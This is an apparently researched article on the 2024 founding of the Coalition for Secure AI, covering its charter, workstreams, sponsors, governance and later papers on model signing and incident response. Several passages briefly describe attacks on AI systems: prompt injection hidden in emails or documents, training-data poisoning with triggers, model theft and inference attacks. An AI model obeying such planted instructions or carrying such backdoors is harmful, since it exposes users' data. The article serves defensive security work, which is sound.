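# The founding of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and its launch at the 2024 Aspen Security Forum

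## What CoSAI is and how it was announced in Aspen

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that writes open guidance and tools for protecting artificial intelligence systems against attack. Fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, founded it and announced it on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a national security conference in Colorado. CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body, which issued a press release the same day. OASIS Open (2024) wrote that developers trying to secure AI were working from a patchwork of often inconsistent guidelines, and that CoSAI would offer shared methods, frameworks and tools. CoSAI would start with three working groups, which it calls workstreams: the software supply chain behind AI systems, preparing defenders for a changing threat landscape, and the governance of AI security.

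AI security here means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse by attackers. OASIS Open listed five dangers. Model theft is the unauthorized copying of a trained model. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and in prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions into text the model will read. Inference attacks use a model's answers to work out private facts about its training data, and "scaled abuse" is misuse in bulk. All five involve someone who intends to misuse the system. Content safety, which CoSAI's charter places out of scope, concerns harmful, false or biased output, which can occur without an attacker. For example, a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has a content safety problem, while one that forwards the patient's records because a stranger planted an instruction in an email has a security problem.

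In practice, safety and security are harder to separate. Two weeks after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, argued in its *Issue Brief* on security practices that nobody can assure the safety of such models without protecting them from theft and misuse. Vivian Schiller of the Aspen Institute drew a second distinction, between keeping AI products secure and what AI does for attackers and defenders everywhere else, in an interview at the Aspen conference for Google's *How AI is changing the cybersecurity landscape* (2024). CoSAI took on parts of both. Its workstream for defenders would produce a framework that keeps pace with the offensive abilities of AI models, according to Google security executives Heather Adkins and Phil Venables in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (2024).

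### The host and its format

OASIS Open began in 1993 as SGML Open, a consortium of vendors and users of a document markup language, and became OASIS in 1998 as its technical work widened, according to OASIS Open's *About Us*. By 2024 it was already involved in security. The US Department of Homeland Security had given it responsibility for developing STIX and TAXII, standards for describing and exchanging information about cyber threats, according to MITRE, an American research non-profit.

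A host like OASIS Open mainly gives a group of companies standing. A company can publish security advice on its own website, but governments may hesitate to cite it. OASIS Open projects can go through its approval process and then on to international bodies such as ISO, IEC and ITU, so that laws and purchasing rules can refer to the result. In a testimonial on the page for OASIS Open's *Open Projects Program*, Christopher Ferris of IBM, later one of CoSAI's founding companies, warns that governments are growing reluctant to endorse open-source work from outside a recognised process. The testimonial is advertising, but it does explain why fourteen firms with large security teams of their own might want to work through a standards body.

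CoSAI is an Open Project, a format that OASIS Open introduced in 2018. Starting one requires a charter, at least one named contributor, and at least one sponsoring organisation that agrees to pay dues above a set minimum. Sponsors can take seats on a Project Governing Board, which guides the project and approves its official releases. Everyone else takes part through the technical work, which OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) allows any person or entity to join, OASIS member or not. Anyone can read the material without logging in, and commenting requires only an account on the code-hosting site GitHub. To change the text or code, contributors sign a licence agreement and submit the change to editors whom the board appoints. Discussions stay on public tools, and no one may delete a contribution.

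So outsiders can make proposals, but a board that includes the paying companies decides what counts as official. In the launch release, OASIS Open promised that "everyone is welcome to contribute technically", the same words it uses on its general page about Open Projects. CoSAI's founders did not have to work out this openness among themselves, because it came with the format. More important for judging the launch, the board may later clarify or narrow a project's scope of work but may not widen it, so the scope in CoSAI's charter carries more weight than launch-day statements usually do.

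### Before Aspen

Google traces CoSAI to its own Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which it released on 8 June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). SAIF is a conceptual framework that covers what an organisation should attend to but not how to engineer it. Under its six elements, an organisation should extend its existing security foundations to AI, include AI in its attack detection and response, automate its defences, keep controls consistent across its platforms, adjust those controls through constant testing, and assess AI risks in the context of the business processes that use AI.

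In the announcement, *Introducing Google's Secure AI Framework*, Google promised to name "key partners and contributors in the coming months" and spoke of building a SAIF community. Its reason came from SLSA, a framework it had helped launch for checking where software comes from and how it was built. Google had concluded from that experience that such efforts last only if a community forms around them. Thirteen months later, SLSA became one of the foundations of CoSAI's supply-chain workstream.

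The period between SAIF's release and CoSAI's launch is known mainly from Google's side. Adkins and Venables called SAIF "just the first step" and wrote that Google had been working to pull the coalition together "over the past year", which puts the start of the effort within weeks of SAIF's release. Google also publicly sought partners on AI security. Dahut and Venables (2023) reported in *How to build a secure foundation for American leadership in AI* that Google hosted government and industry leaders at a forum on the subject in October 2023, but they did not mention a coalition. Google did not say when each of the other thirteen firms joined or on what terms.

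The founders' accounts differ on how much of SAIF went into CoSAI. Google announced that the new forum would "leverage Google's Secure AI Framework". In Cisco's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*, Omar Santos, one of the two chairs of the governing board, wrote only that members such as Google "may contribute" existing work, including SAIF. OASIS Open's press release did not mention SAIF, but four of the five dangers it listed appear in substance in Google's 2023 SAIF announcement, and only scaled abuse is new. Security specialists already knew these categories well by 2024, so the overlap does not prove that Google drafted CoSAI's scope, but it does show that little in CoSAI's aims would have surprised a company already following SAIF.

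Other industry bodies with many of the same members were already active. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives the group's purpose as the safe development of the most advanced models through safety research, shared evaluations and the exchange of information with governments. Only organisations that develop and deploy such models could join. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the forum's announcement, and two months later every member except Meta was a founder of CoSAI.

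The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that issues security guidance and certifications for cloud computing, worked in an area closer to CoSAI's. On 12 December 2023 it launched an AI Safety Initiative in partnership with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). The initiative covered security as well as safety. It planned to write and openly share guidelines and tools for customers of any size, and it already had four working groups and more than 1,500 expert participants. Venables, speaking for Google Cloud, used the launch to recommend industry standards similar to SAIF. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, also endorsed the initiative, and seven months later he endorsed CoSAI.

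All five of the Cloud Security Alliance's corporate partners later founded a second body with a similar promise of free, practical guidance. CoSAI differed partly in its narrower subject and partly in its host's route to formal standards. Santos wrote that CoSAI "complements existing AI initiatives", and both Google and Cisco said it would collaborate with the Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI, the Open Source Security Foundation and MLCommons. Cisco added the US standards agency NIST. Neither company named the Alliance. Their lists were examples and may have been incomplete, but the launch-day announcements did not explain how CoSAI would avoid repeating the Alliance's work.

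### The breakfast of 18 July

The Aspen Security Forum is an unusual place to announce a technical standards project, because an announcement there would reach policymakers sooner than the engineers who were to use the guidance. The Aspen Strategy Group organises the forum each summer for ministers, generals, diplomats, executives and journalists. The 15th annual meeting ran from 16 to 19 July 2024. Its speakers included the US secretary of state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the national security adviser, and most sessions dealt with China, Ukraine, the Middle East and military power.

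The Aspen Security Forum (2024) scheduled an "AI Security Breakfast at the Google Pavilion" from 7:45 to 8:45 on 18 July, before the day's main programme. The speakers were Heather Adkins of Google, Bruce Andrews, who handled government affairs for Intel, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, and J.R. Rao, who led technology for security research at an IBM laboratory. Leigh Palmer of Google Public Sector moderated. All five worked for companies that founded CoSAI, but the agenda entry does not mention the coalition.

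This breakfast was probably the launch, though this is an inference. CoSAI's *The Aspen Security Forum Hosts the CoSAI Launch* (2024), posted the same day, says that CoSAI made its debut at the Forum "this morning". Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* reports that Adkins spoke about it at "an Aspen Security Forum event", and the breakfast is the only session on the agenda that lists Adkins. A separate press event missing from the public agenda would also fit these facts. The launch most likely took place in a sponsor's pavilion before the day's first main-stage session, so CoSAI's headline gives the Forum's organisers a larger role than the agenda supports.

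Four of CoSAI's fourteen founders also helped pay for the conference at which they announced it. *Leaders from the United States and around the world* (2024), an Aspen Institute press release from the month before, lists Google and Microsoft in the first group of the Forum's funders, Amazon Web Services in the second, and Intel among the companies giving "additional support". Mastercard, Lockheed Martin and the Rockefeller Foundation paid too, and the funding does not show that anyone bought the launch a place on the programme. The choice of venue is only weak evidence that the Forum's organisers, or the officials attending, had looked at the project and approved of it.

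According to Axios, Adkins told the audience that this was the industry acting as a coalition, and said "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation." Adkins also credited earlier coalitions of this kind with much of the progress in other areas of cybersecurity, and added that CoSAI was accepting new members. The statement that CoSAI is not a regulation is accurate, since the Open Project format doesn't oblige any company, even a sponsor, to follow what a project publishes. It is unclear from the remark whether the founders saw voluntary guidance as a supplement to regulation or as a reason to have less of it.

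### The question on the main stage

Someone asked Google nearly that question the next day, when Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, sat on a panel about trust in the digital economy. The other panelists were Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber; Jeremy Fleming, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and Jon Huntsman of Mastercard. The panelists were preoccupied with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which had disabled computers around the world overnight. The moderator, Steve Clemons of the *National Interest*, had not been able to get a key to his hotel room, and the Situation Room had called Neuberger at 4 a.m.

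Walker brought up CoSAI when asked whether AI would make matters better or worse, according to the transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024). Walker argued that AI could reverse the "defender's dilemma", in which a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once. Walker then said "we announced" the coalition "just yesterday". It built on Google's framework and would bring together the companies that develop AI and, increasingly, those that deploy it. They would share good practice and work on secure software supply chains, because "you are only as strong as your weakest vendor". The remark about vendors was apt given that morning's outage, but the outage was a poor example of the threats CoSAI was meant to address, since Neuberger attributed it to a problem with a patch and did not believe it was malicious.

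Clemons then asked how Walker rated the government as a partner, and whether the consortium was smarter on these issues than the US government or the EU's, or whether the companies were trying to "carve out areas" that they did not want governments to regulate.

Walker took up the first of these, saying that government had "gotten a lot better" but that federal agencies still had work to do in coordinating with one another and with the states. (The transcript is garbled here, and its stray phrase about a "breakfast announcement" is not evidence about the launch.) Walker then said that the federal government did two thirds of the country's research and development in the 1960s and that the private sector now does 80 per cent, so "our mindsets" have to adjust. Companies, in Walker's account, would bring their best research to the problem and coordinate with the federal government, which would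 act as convener.

The figures are relevant to who has the expertise, so they offer a hint about who was smarter. Walker neither confirmed nor denied anything about regulation, and he did not mention the EU. Clemons did not press the point and moved on to Huntsman. Later in the session, Walker acknowledged a need for "balanced innovation and regulatory frameworks" in a passage mainly about the benefits of AI. He did not say what such frameworks should cover or how CoSAI's voluntary guidance would relate to them.

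## What the charter set out to do

The charter, which OASIS Open linked from its launch press release, is more specific about what CoSAI's guidance would contain than Walker, who told the Aspen audience little about it. It starts from the same problem as the press release, which is that guidance is inconsistent and "siloed".

The charter sets three aims. Under "advancement", members would pool their researchers and industry experts to identify threats and develop defences. Under "standardization", they would promote common frameworks, guidelines and evaluation methods across industries. Under "democratization", they would publish resources and open-source tools for developers "regardless of their experience or budget". The licences support this last aim by letting even a small company build a product on CoSAI's work without paying or asking permission. Documents and data are under CC-BY 4.0,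 which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, if they give credit. Code is under Apache 2.0, which allows similar reuse.

The founders saw that another body issuing guidelines could easily make fragmentation worse, since the charter commits CoSAI to working with other groups "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts". It also names the Cloud Security Alliance, which Google and Cisco had left out of their launch posts, but leaves the details of any collaboration to the working groups. In an interview at the Black Hat security conference the next month for Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA*, Jason Clinton of Anthropic still described contacting the Alliance as a plan. By July 2026 the Alliance had joined CoSAI's Technical Steering Committee, according to CoSAI (2026).

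### Which dangers count

The scope is "broad by design" and covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely. The charter's examples match the five dangers in the press release, but it splits attacks on private data into more categories.

A thief can steal a model by copying its files, or by querying it enough to train an imitation on its answers. An attacker can poison training data by planting text on web pages that a developer will later collect, and the resulting model may misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) describes how a prompt injection can be hidden in a reference document or an image that the model reads while it answers a question.

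The remaining attacks target the training data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in that data, which is damaging if, say, every record came from a patient with the same disease. Model inversion reconstructs features of the data, such as an approximate face, from the model's outputs. Gradient inversion reconstructs data from gradients, the correction signals that computers may exchange when they train a model jointly. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to repeat confidential material it has memorised.

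The charter excludes content safety issues, including misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation and phishing content. Malware and phishing stand out because the person asking for them usually has a victim in mind. Excluding them also seems odd given that there is a workstream on the "offensive cybersecurity capabilities" of AI models.

The two are compatible, though. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot to write ransomware, then uses it to attack a hospital. Content safety covers whether the chatbot refuses and how its developer trains it to refuse, and CoSAI leaves that work to others. The hospital needs quick patching and good detection whether a person or a model wrote the code, and advice on that belongs to CoSAI's workstream for defenders.

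This leaves some questions about scope unresolved. The charter defines CoSAI's goal as reducing security risks "specific to AI systems", but the hospital may not use AI at all. Scaled abuse is in scope, and mass-produced phishing is an obvious case of it. CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* lists advice on preventing the abuse of public language models among the planned outputs for defenders, and that advice would be hard to write without discussing what abusers ask the models to produce.

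CoSAI has since narrowed its scope, as OASIS Open's rules permit. A scope statement in its 2025 papers also excludes ethics, fairness, explainability, consumer privacy, deepfakes and "safety" in general.

### Tracing where a model came from

Clinton told Infosecurity Magazine that the founders chose the three workstreams based on their conversations with companies trying to adopt AI and on those companies' concerns. That is plausible, but it is probably only a partial explanation for the supply-chain workstream. Google (2023) was already proposing to apply SLSA to machine learning nine months before the launch. The charter's first task for the workstream, to "extend SLSA Provenance to AI models", repeats almost word for word what Adkins and Venables described as Google's own continuing work.

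Provenance is a record of where something came from and what people did to it. A build system that follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) guards against tampering and issues a signed record of everything that went into the product. For an ordinary program, that record mostly covers source code and borrowed libraries. A model's record would also need to cover the training data, any earlier model it started from, and the training settings. The charter raises the questions of who trained a model, whether they did it in a secure and auditable way, and whether anyone has tampered with it since.

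CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how a company could check whether a model has been altered since its developer signed it. Suppose an insurer wants to use a model from a public hub, a website that stores and distributes models. Before publishing the model, its developer computes a short string, called a hash, from the contents of each file. Any change to a file produces a different hash. The developer lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it cryptographically.

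The insurer downloads the files, the manifest and the signature. It decides whether it trusts the signer's identity, then checks that the signature is valid. Next it recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If someone at the hub has altered any of the files, a hash will not match and the insurer can reject the model.

This shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not who trained the model, because the signer could have signed someone else's work. For that, the insurer needs a provenance claim, a signed statement that the model came from a particular process with particular inputs. The insurer still relies on the signer's honesty, and if the statement proves false, its main remedy is to trust that signer less in future.

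If a developer signs a model only on publication, an employee could alter it after training and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, and checking the signature both after downloading the model and just before loading it. Even if every signature is valid, the model may still be inaccurate or unfair.

Clinton had described much the same idea at Black Hat, calling it "a super powerful control". Every piece of information would be signed as it moved through the development pipeline, and the customer could follow the signatures through to deployment.

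The workstream's first paper, *Establish Risks and Controls*, came out in June 2025 and surveys threats to the data, models, applications and infrastructure in an AI supply chain. It leaves model signing for later publications. CoSAI wrote only that it expected to "review and discuss" SLSA for model development, the first task in the charter. *Signing ML Artifacts* followed in September 2025 and sets out three levels of maturity. At the first, a developer signs a model as a single product. At the second, signatures form a chain linking an adapted model to its parent. At the third, signed records carry enough detail for software to check a model automatically against a company's policies. On 5 October 2026 CoSAI introduced another maturity model, AIMM, for the integrity and provenance of AI components.

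CoSAI's contribution to model signing was mostly to explain and endorse a practice that some of its members were already developing. The format it recommends came from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, and NVIDIA had been using it for every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, six months before CoSAI's paper. Some of the same people worked on both efforts. Mihai Maruseac of Google, an editor of both CoSAI papers, helped announce the foundation's first stable release of the signing software and credited CoSAI with proposals for extending it beyond models and datasets.

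### Preparing defenders

The charter planned for the second workstream to develop a "defender's framework" to identify the investments needed to counter the offensive abilities of "current and potential AI models". The investments were supposed to scale with those abilities. For example, if models became much better at finding flaws in old software, a company using the framework might spend more on replacing that software. The charter does not explain how CoSAI would measure such advances or use them to give spending advice.

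Clinton justified the workstream by predicting that AI would speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities within a few years. Even organisations that never adopted AI would be affected, and Clinton said the question then was "what do you do about it?"

*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025), the workstream's first paper, mostly addresses a different question, with "a deliberate focus on the security of AI systems". CoSAI's board approved it on 14 July 2025. It includes attackers' use of AI as one of three kinds of risk, alongside attacks on AI systems and bad decisions by compromised models inside a business.

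Its practical advice is mainly for companies that run AI. Security teams should monitor prompts as well as network traffic, because blocking a suspicious internet address does little against an attack written in ordinary language. When a model starts leaking data, they should restrict access to it, filter its output and keep the prompts and responses as evidence. The paper also criticises existing frameworks such as NIST's, which assumes conventional software releases, while companies may update their models continuously. These points are useful, and the paper identifies gaps that deserve investment. But the advice would offer little to a hospital that has no AI of its own and faces the situation Clinton described.

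CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (27 October 2025) offers playbooks for AI-specific incidents and covers data poisoning, model theft, prompt injection and inference attacks, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). In September 2026 the workstream released *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, which treats the AI system as a possible insider threat and argues that the model cannot be left to decide what the system may do. The workstream has published steadily, but none of these papers has the charter's investment framework as its main subject.

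### Governance and the return of SAIF

For the third workstream, the founders planned a taxonomy of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. The taxonomy would give companies a common list of what can go wrong and which measures help. Companies could use the checklist and scorecard to assess and report their readiness. Clinton called the field "the wild west" and said that people could not yet distinguish a severe AI risk from a mild one.

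The charter named this workstream "AI Security and Privacy Governance", but OASIS Open left out "privacy" in its press release the same day. CoSAI now calls the workstream "AI Security Risk Governance", and the planned taxonomy is now "security-focused" as well.

Most of the taxonomy came from Google. Google's launch-day promise that CoSAI would "leverage" SAIF went further than the charter, which calls SAIF "separate from this initiative" and lets Google decide whether to contribute any of it. Other members have the same choice about their in-house work. The charter more accurately describes the position in July 2024, when CoSAI had no right to SAIF.

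On 16 September 2025, fourteen months after CoSAI's launch, Google donated SAIF data to the coalition, including a Risk Map that now bears CoSAI's name, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). J.R. Rao of IBM said the donation would "significantly accelerate" the workstreams, especially the one on governance. Google Cloud describes the donation as SAIF "components", so Google may not have handed over the whole framework. Google's version of the map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, shows where 15 common risks arise, and matches each risk with controls. CoSAI's June 2025 supply-chain paper had used the same four parts, and two of its three editors worked at Google. SAIF may well have shaped CoSAI's work before the donation, although the division is natural enough that the match could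 be a coincidence.

CoSAI (2025) followed the donation with *Operationalizing the CoSAI Risk Map* on 23 December. Neither the checklist nor the scorecard appears among the publications in CoSAI's two-year review of July 2026. The closest thing to them is a questionnaire Google released in October 2024, which gives a company a report of its AI risks and suggested remedies (Google, *SAIF Risk Assessment*). CoSAI (2024) recommended it as a way to "apply CoSAI best practices", eight months before the first entry in CoSAI's own list of guidance.

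A later CoSAI paper, *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, approved on 26 May 2026, does address governance directly, although the defenders' workstream issued it. It divides an AI system into five layers and assigns each component exactly one accountable party. In its main example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model's provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, while the cloud platform is responsible for keeping customers' systems isolated from each other. The application's developer is responsible for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The company that deployed the chatbot was responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach. The framework does not rank risks by severity, the gap Clinton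 had complained about.

### The two deadlines

The charter contains only two dated commitments. By the end of the fourth quarter, evidently of 2024, CoSAI would produce a paper surveying the landscape and its members' expertise in each of the three workstreams. It would hold a media event by the first quarter of 2025 to share the findings.

CoSAI missed the first deadline. The earliest entry in its *Security Guidance* list dates from 25 June 2025. The governing board had approved the supply-chain survey on 12 June, more than five months late, and it approved the defenders' paper a month later. CoSAI's releases describe both as landscape papers. The list contains no landscape paper on governance. The timetable was probably unrealistic from the start, because CoSAI announced its Technical Steering Committee only on 15 October 2024, which left the workstreams eleven weeks.

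It is unclear whether the media event took place. If CoSAI held it on time, it had no approved survey to present.

### No duty to adopt

Like the Open Project format, the charter does not require members to use what CoSAI produces. A founder could help write the guidance on model signing and continue to publish unsigned models without breaking the charter's terms. Members also do not have to report whether they follow the guidance, so the charter gives outsiders no way to measure progress towards "standardization". NVIDIA voluntarily signs the models in its catalogue, but it started before CoSAI recommended the practice.

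Both supply-chain papers from 2025 are labelled "Non-Standards Track", a category OASIS Open uses for documents not meant to become formal standards. A government can still cite them as industry guidance, but they are not on the path to international standardisation that made OASIS Open attractive as a host.

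## Who the founding sponsors were and what sponsorship gave them

The charter doesn't oblige anyone to follow CoSAI's guidance, so much depends on which companies joined and what each would promise individually. Six of the fourteen founders were Premier Sponsors, and the other eight were General Sponsors, the cheaper tier.

| Founder | Main business | Tier | Who signed its launch statement |
|---|---|---|---|
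| Anthropic | AI models | General | Jason Clinton, chief information security officer |
| Cohere | AI models | General | Prutha Parikh, head of security |
| OpenAI | AI models | General | Nick Hamilton, head of governance, risk and compliance |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | General | Paul Vixie, deputy chief information security officer, Amazon Web Services |
| Google | Cloud computing | Premier | Heather Adkins, cybersecurity resilience officer |
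| IBM | Cloud computing and business software | Premier | Alessandro Curioni, director of IBM Research Zurich |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Premier | Yonatan Zunger, corporate vice president, AI safety and security |
| Intel | Chips | Premier | Dhinesh Manoharan, general manager, security for AI and security research |
| NVIDIA | Chips | Premier | Daniel Rohrer, vice president of software product security |
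| Chainguard | Software security | General | Kim Lewandowski, co-founder and chief product officer |
| Cisco | Networking and security | General | Omar Santos, distinguished engineer |
| Wiz | Cloud security | General | Ryan Kazanciyan, chief information security officer |
| PayPal | Payments | Premier | Shaun Khalfan, chief information security officer |
| GenLab | Venture studio, which starts and backs companies | General | Daniel Riedel, founder |

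The four cloud companies also build AI models, so half of the founders were model developers in some sense. PayPal was unusual in joining mainly as a user of AI. The tiers are a poor guide to size or importance. PayPal paid for the Premier tier, but Amazon and Cisco, both far larger, did not, and neither did any of the three specialist model developers. In the launch release, OASIS Open described CoSAI as bringing together industry leaders, academics and other experts, but every founder was a company.

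### What the founders promised

Nine of the fourteen signatories had security in their job titles. Of the others, Santos works on AI security and Hamilton on compliance. By September 2024, seven of the fourteen held their company's seat on the Project Governing Board, according to the roster in CoSAI's *Leadership Team*.

Most of the sponsors pledged expertise and collaboration. Hamilton wrote that OpenAI aimed to "contribute our expertise and resources", and Lewandowski offered Chainguard's experience of building secure systems. Nobody named a sum of money, a number of staff or a specific technology. Adkins, writing for Google, described only what CoSAI would do for other organisations.

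None of the fourteen sponsors promised to adopt what CoSAI produced. Riedel came closest, writing that GenLab would help promote good practices "within its own companies and the broader global ecosystem". Others instead described their firms as already good at security. Clinton wrote that building secure models had been "core to our mission from the start", and Vixie made a similar claim about Amazon's AI infrastructure.

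Some of the wording was also shared. Lewandowski repeated the release's complaint about "inconsistent and siloed" guidelines, and Intel used the same phrase in a longer post. Intel was a little more concrete, offering its expertise in security assurance and presenting CoSAI as a complement to another open project it had helped found, but it did not promise adoption either.

This omission meant little in July 2024, because CoSAI had published no guidance and few companies would commit to following guidance that did not yet exist. The first anniversary is a better test, because CoSAI's first papers were out by then. Ten of the fourteen founders contributed to the new statements that OASIS Open gathered for *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025), and none reported changing its own practice because of CoSAI. The clearest claim of that kind came from VE3, which had joined two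 months after the launch. Its managing director credited CoSAI's frameworks with "shaping internal practices".

### What a sponsor paid for

In September 2025 the Premier tier cost $70,000 a year, according to OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project*. General Sponsors with 2,000 or more employees paid $31,500, and smaller firms paid less, down to $2,600 for those with fewer than ten employees. Universities and non-profit trade associations paid $1,300. CoSAI's *Join Us* listed the same prices in August 2026. The founders may have paid different amounts in July 2024.

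At those prices, six Premier Sponsors would together bring in $420,000 a year. That is a small sum for such companies, and it pays for administration, managing intellectual property, outreach and events. The larger contribution is staff time, since most sponsors of OASIS Open's projects have several employees doing technical work.

A sponsor in either tier can take one seat on the governing board, with one vote, and help decide which documents go forward as standards. A Premier Sponsor also gets a dedicated press release and a more prominent logo, and it can direct up to $20,000 of its dues to a service or activity of its choice if the board approves. For a company as large as Cisco, the Premier tier would cost $38,500 more than the other tier.

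CoSAI's rules, which the board approved in August 2024 and updated in October 2025, give each Premier Sponsor and each founding sponsor the option of a seat on the Technical Steering Committee (CoSAI, 2024). This gave founders an advantage over companies that joined the General tier later. GenLab had the same right to a seat as Google, though it probably paid much less.

Sponsors can also stand for election to OASIS Open's board of directors. In September 2025, the directors included employees of Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and EY, a consulting firm that became a sponsor after the founding, according to OASIS Open's *Board of Directors*.

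### How CoSAI makes decisions

The governing board decides which workstreams exist and makes the final decision on what they publish. Besides the sponsors' representatives, it has one voting member from the Technical Steering Committee, who must come from outside the sponsors so that no company has two votes. The committee reserves at least two seats for outsiders, with at most one per workstream. But the governing board appoints those members, so the sponsors have already approved anyone who can become the outside member of their board.

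A paper on model signing, for example, would start in a workstream, where anyone may help draft it. Drafting runs on "lazy consensus", which means a proposed change stands unless someone objects. For a major change, the author should allow at least seven working days for comments. When the workstream's contributors agree on the text, their leads ask the steering committee and the governing board to review it for five days. A majority of the committee must then vote for it. Finally, the board calls for consensus over three to five days, or it can hold a vote instead.

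A formal specification, the first step towards an OASIS standard, needs more support. OASIS Open's *Special Majority* defines the threshold as at least two thirds of the board's voting members voting for and no more than a quarter voting against. If only the fourteen founders were voting, four votes against could have blocked a specification, so the six Premier Sponsors could have done so by themselves. By September 2024 the board had 28 members, half of them from the founders. Blocking a specification then took eight votes against, so the original Premier Sponsors would have needed two more votes.

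OASIS Open does not formally require adoption until the next step, when the board needs three statements of use to put a specification forward as an OASIS standard. CoSAI could therefore publish guidance for years without anyone having to show that it works in practice, but it could not turn that guidance into a standard without those statements.

Non-sponsors can do almost everything except vote on the board, and even that is possible for someone the steering committee picks as its representative. According to CoSAI, non-sponsors can lead workstreams and become maintainers, who review and merge contributions. People who contribute on behalf of an employer need the employer to sign the licence agreement as well, which could slow down an engineer whose company has no interest in CoSAI.

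Sarah Novotny represented GenLab on the governing board in 2024. By June 2025 she was co-leading a new workstream on AI agents as an independent consultant, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025). The other five workstream leads OASIS Open named that summer all worked for sponsors: Cohere, Wiz, IBM, Cisco and Trend Micro.

### The four chairs

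David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco were the governing board's first co-chairs. LaBianca was responsible for SAIF, CoSAI's main precursor, at Google, and Santos sat on the board of directors of OASIS Open, CoSAI's host. Santos became co-chair even though Cisco was a lower-tier sponsor. The chairs call meetings and organise decisions, and the board can remove them at any time by majority vote.

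The Technical Steering Committee took three months longer to form. On 15 October 2024 OASIS Open announced in *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024) that J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic would co-chair it. Rao had spoken at the Aspen breakfast and already held IBM's seat on the governing board. The committee's main tasks are to work with the board to set a roadmap for each workstream, choose the workstreams' leads and check that the work gets done.

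All four chairs came from founding companies, two from each tier. The founders lost their majority on the board within about two months of the launch, but the same four chairs were still in post in July 2026, according to CoSAI.

### Sponsors since the launch

CoSAI more than doubled in size on 19 September 2024. It added EY and three security companies, Protect AI, Trend Micro and Zscaler, as Premier Sponsors, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024). Sixteen General Sponsors joined at the same time, including Dell, Mozilla and Thomson Reuters. Palo Alto Networks and Snyk, also security companies, had joined the Premier tier by June 2025. Security companies then made up five of the eleven Premier Sponsors, up from none of the original six.

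Meta, which was not among the founders, joined as a Premier Sponsor in February 2026 (OASIS Open, *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*, 2026). By July 2026, Scott Bratsman of Meta sat on the governing board, according to CoSAI's *Leadership Team*. None of these OASIS Open announcements names Apple as a sponsor, although the later ones name only some of the General Sponsors.

Intel is the only founder that clearly changed tier. It was missing from the Premier list in June 2025, and a month later OASIS Open quoted it among the General Sponsors without explaining the move. The other five founding Premier Sponsors were still in that tier in February 2026.

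Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI were no longer on the Premier list by then. CoSAI told its members that Palo Alto Networks had agreed in 2025 to buy Protect AI, which may explain why Protect AI was gone. Palo Alto Networks itself may have moved to the General tier. OASIS Open counted "more than 45" partner organisations in July 2025 and "more than 40" in February 2026, so the membership may have shrunk slightly, but the figures are too imprecise to be sure.

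There is no good evidence that any founder has left. Chainguard, Microsoft, OpenAI and PayPal gave no statement for the anniversary, but Microsoft and PayPal remained Premier Sponsors, and Ian Brelinsky of OpenAI had helped present CoSAI's work at the RSA security conference that year. The lack of a statement is, by itself, weak evidence that Chainguard left.

Google agreed in March 2025 to buy Wiz, another founding sponsor. OASIS Open still quoted Wiz separately from Google that July. CoSAI's rules allow each legal entity at most one voting seat on the steering committee, but a subsidiary can remain a separate legal entity. Red Hat, which IBM owns, takes part in CoSAI under its own name.

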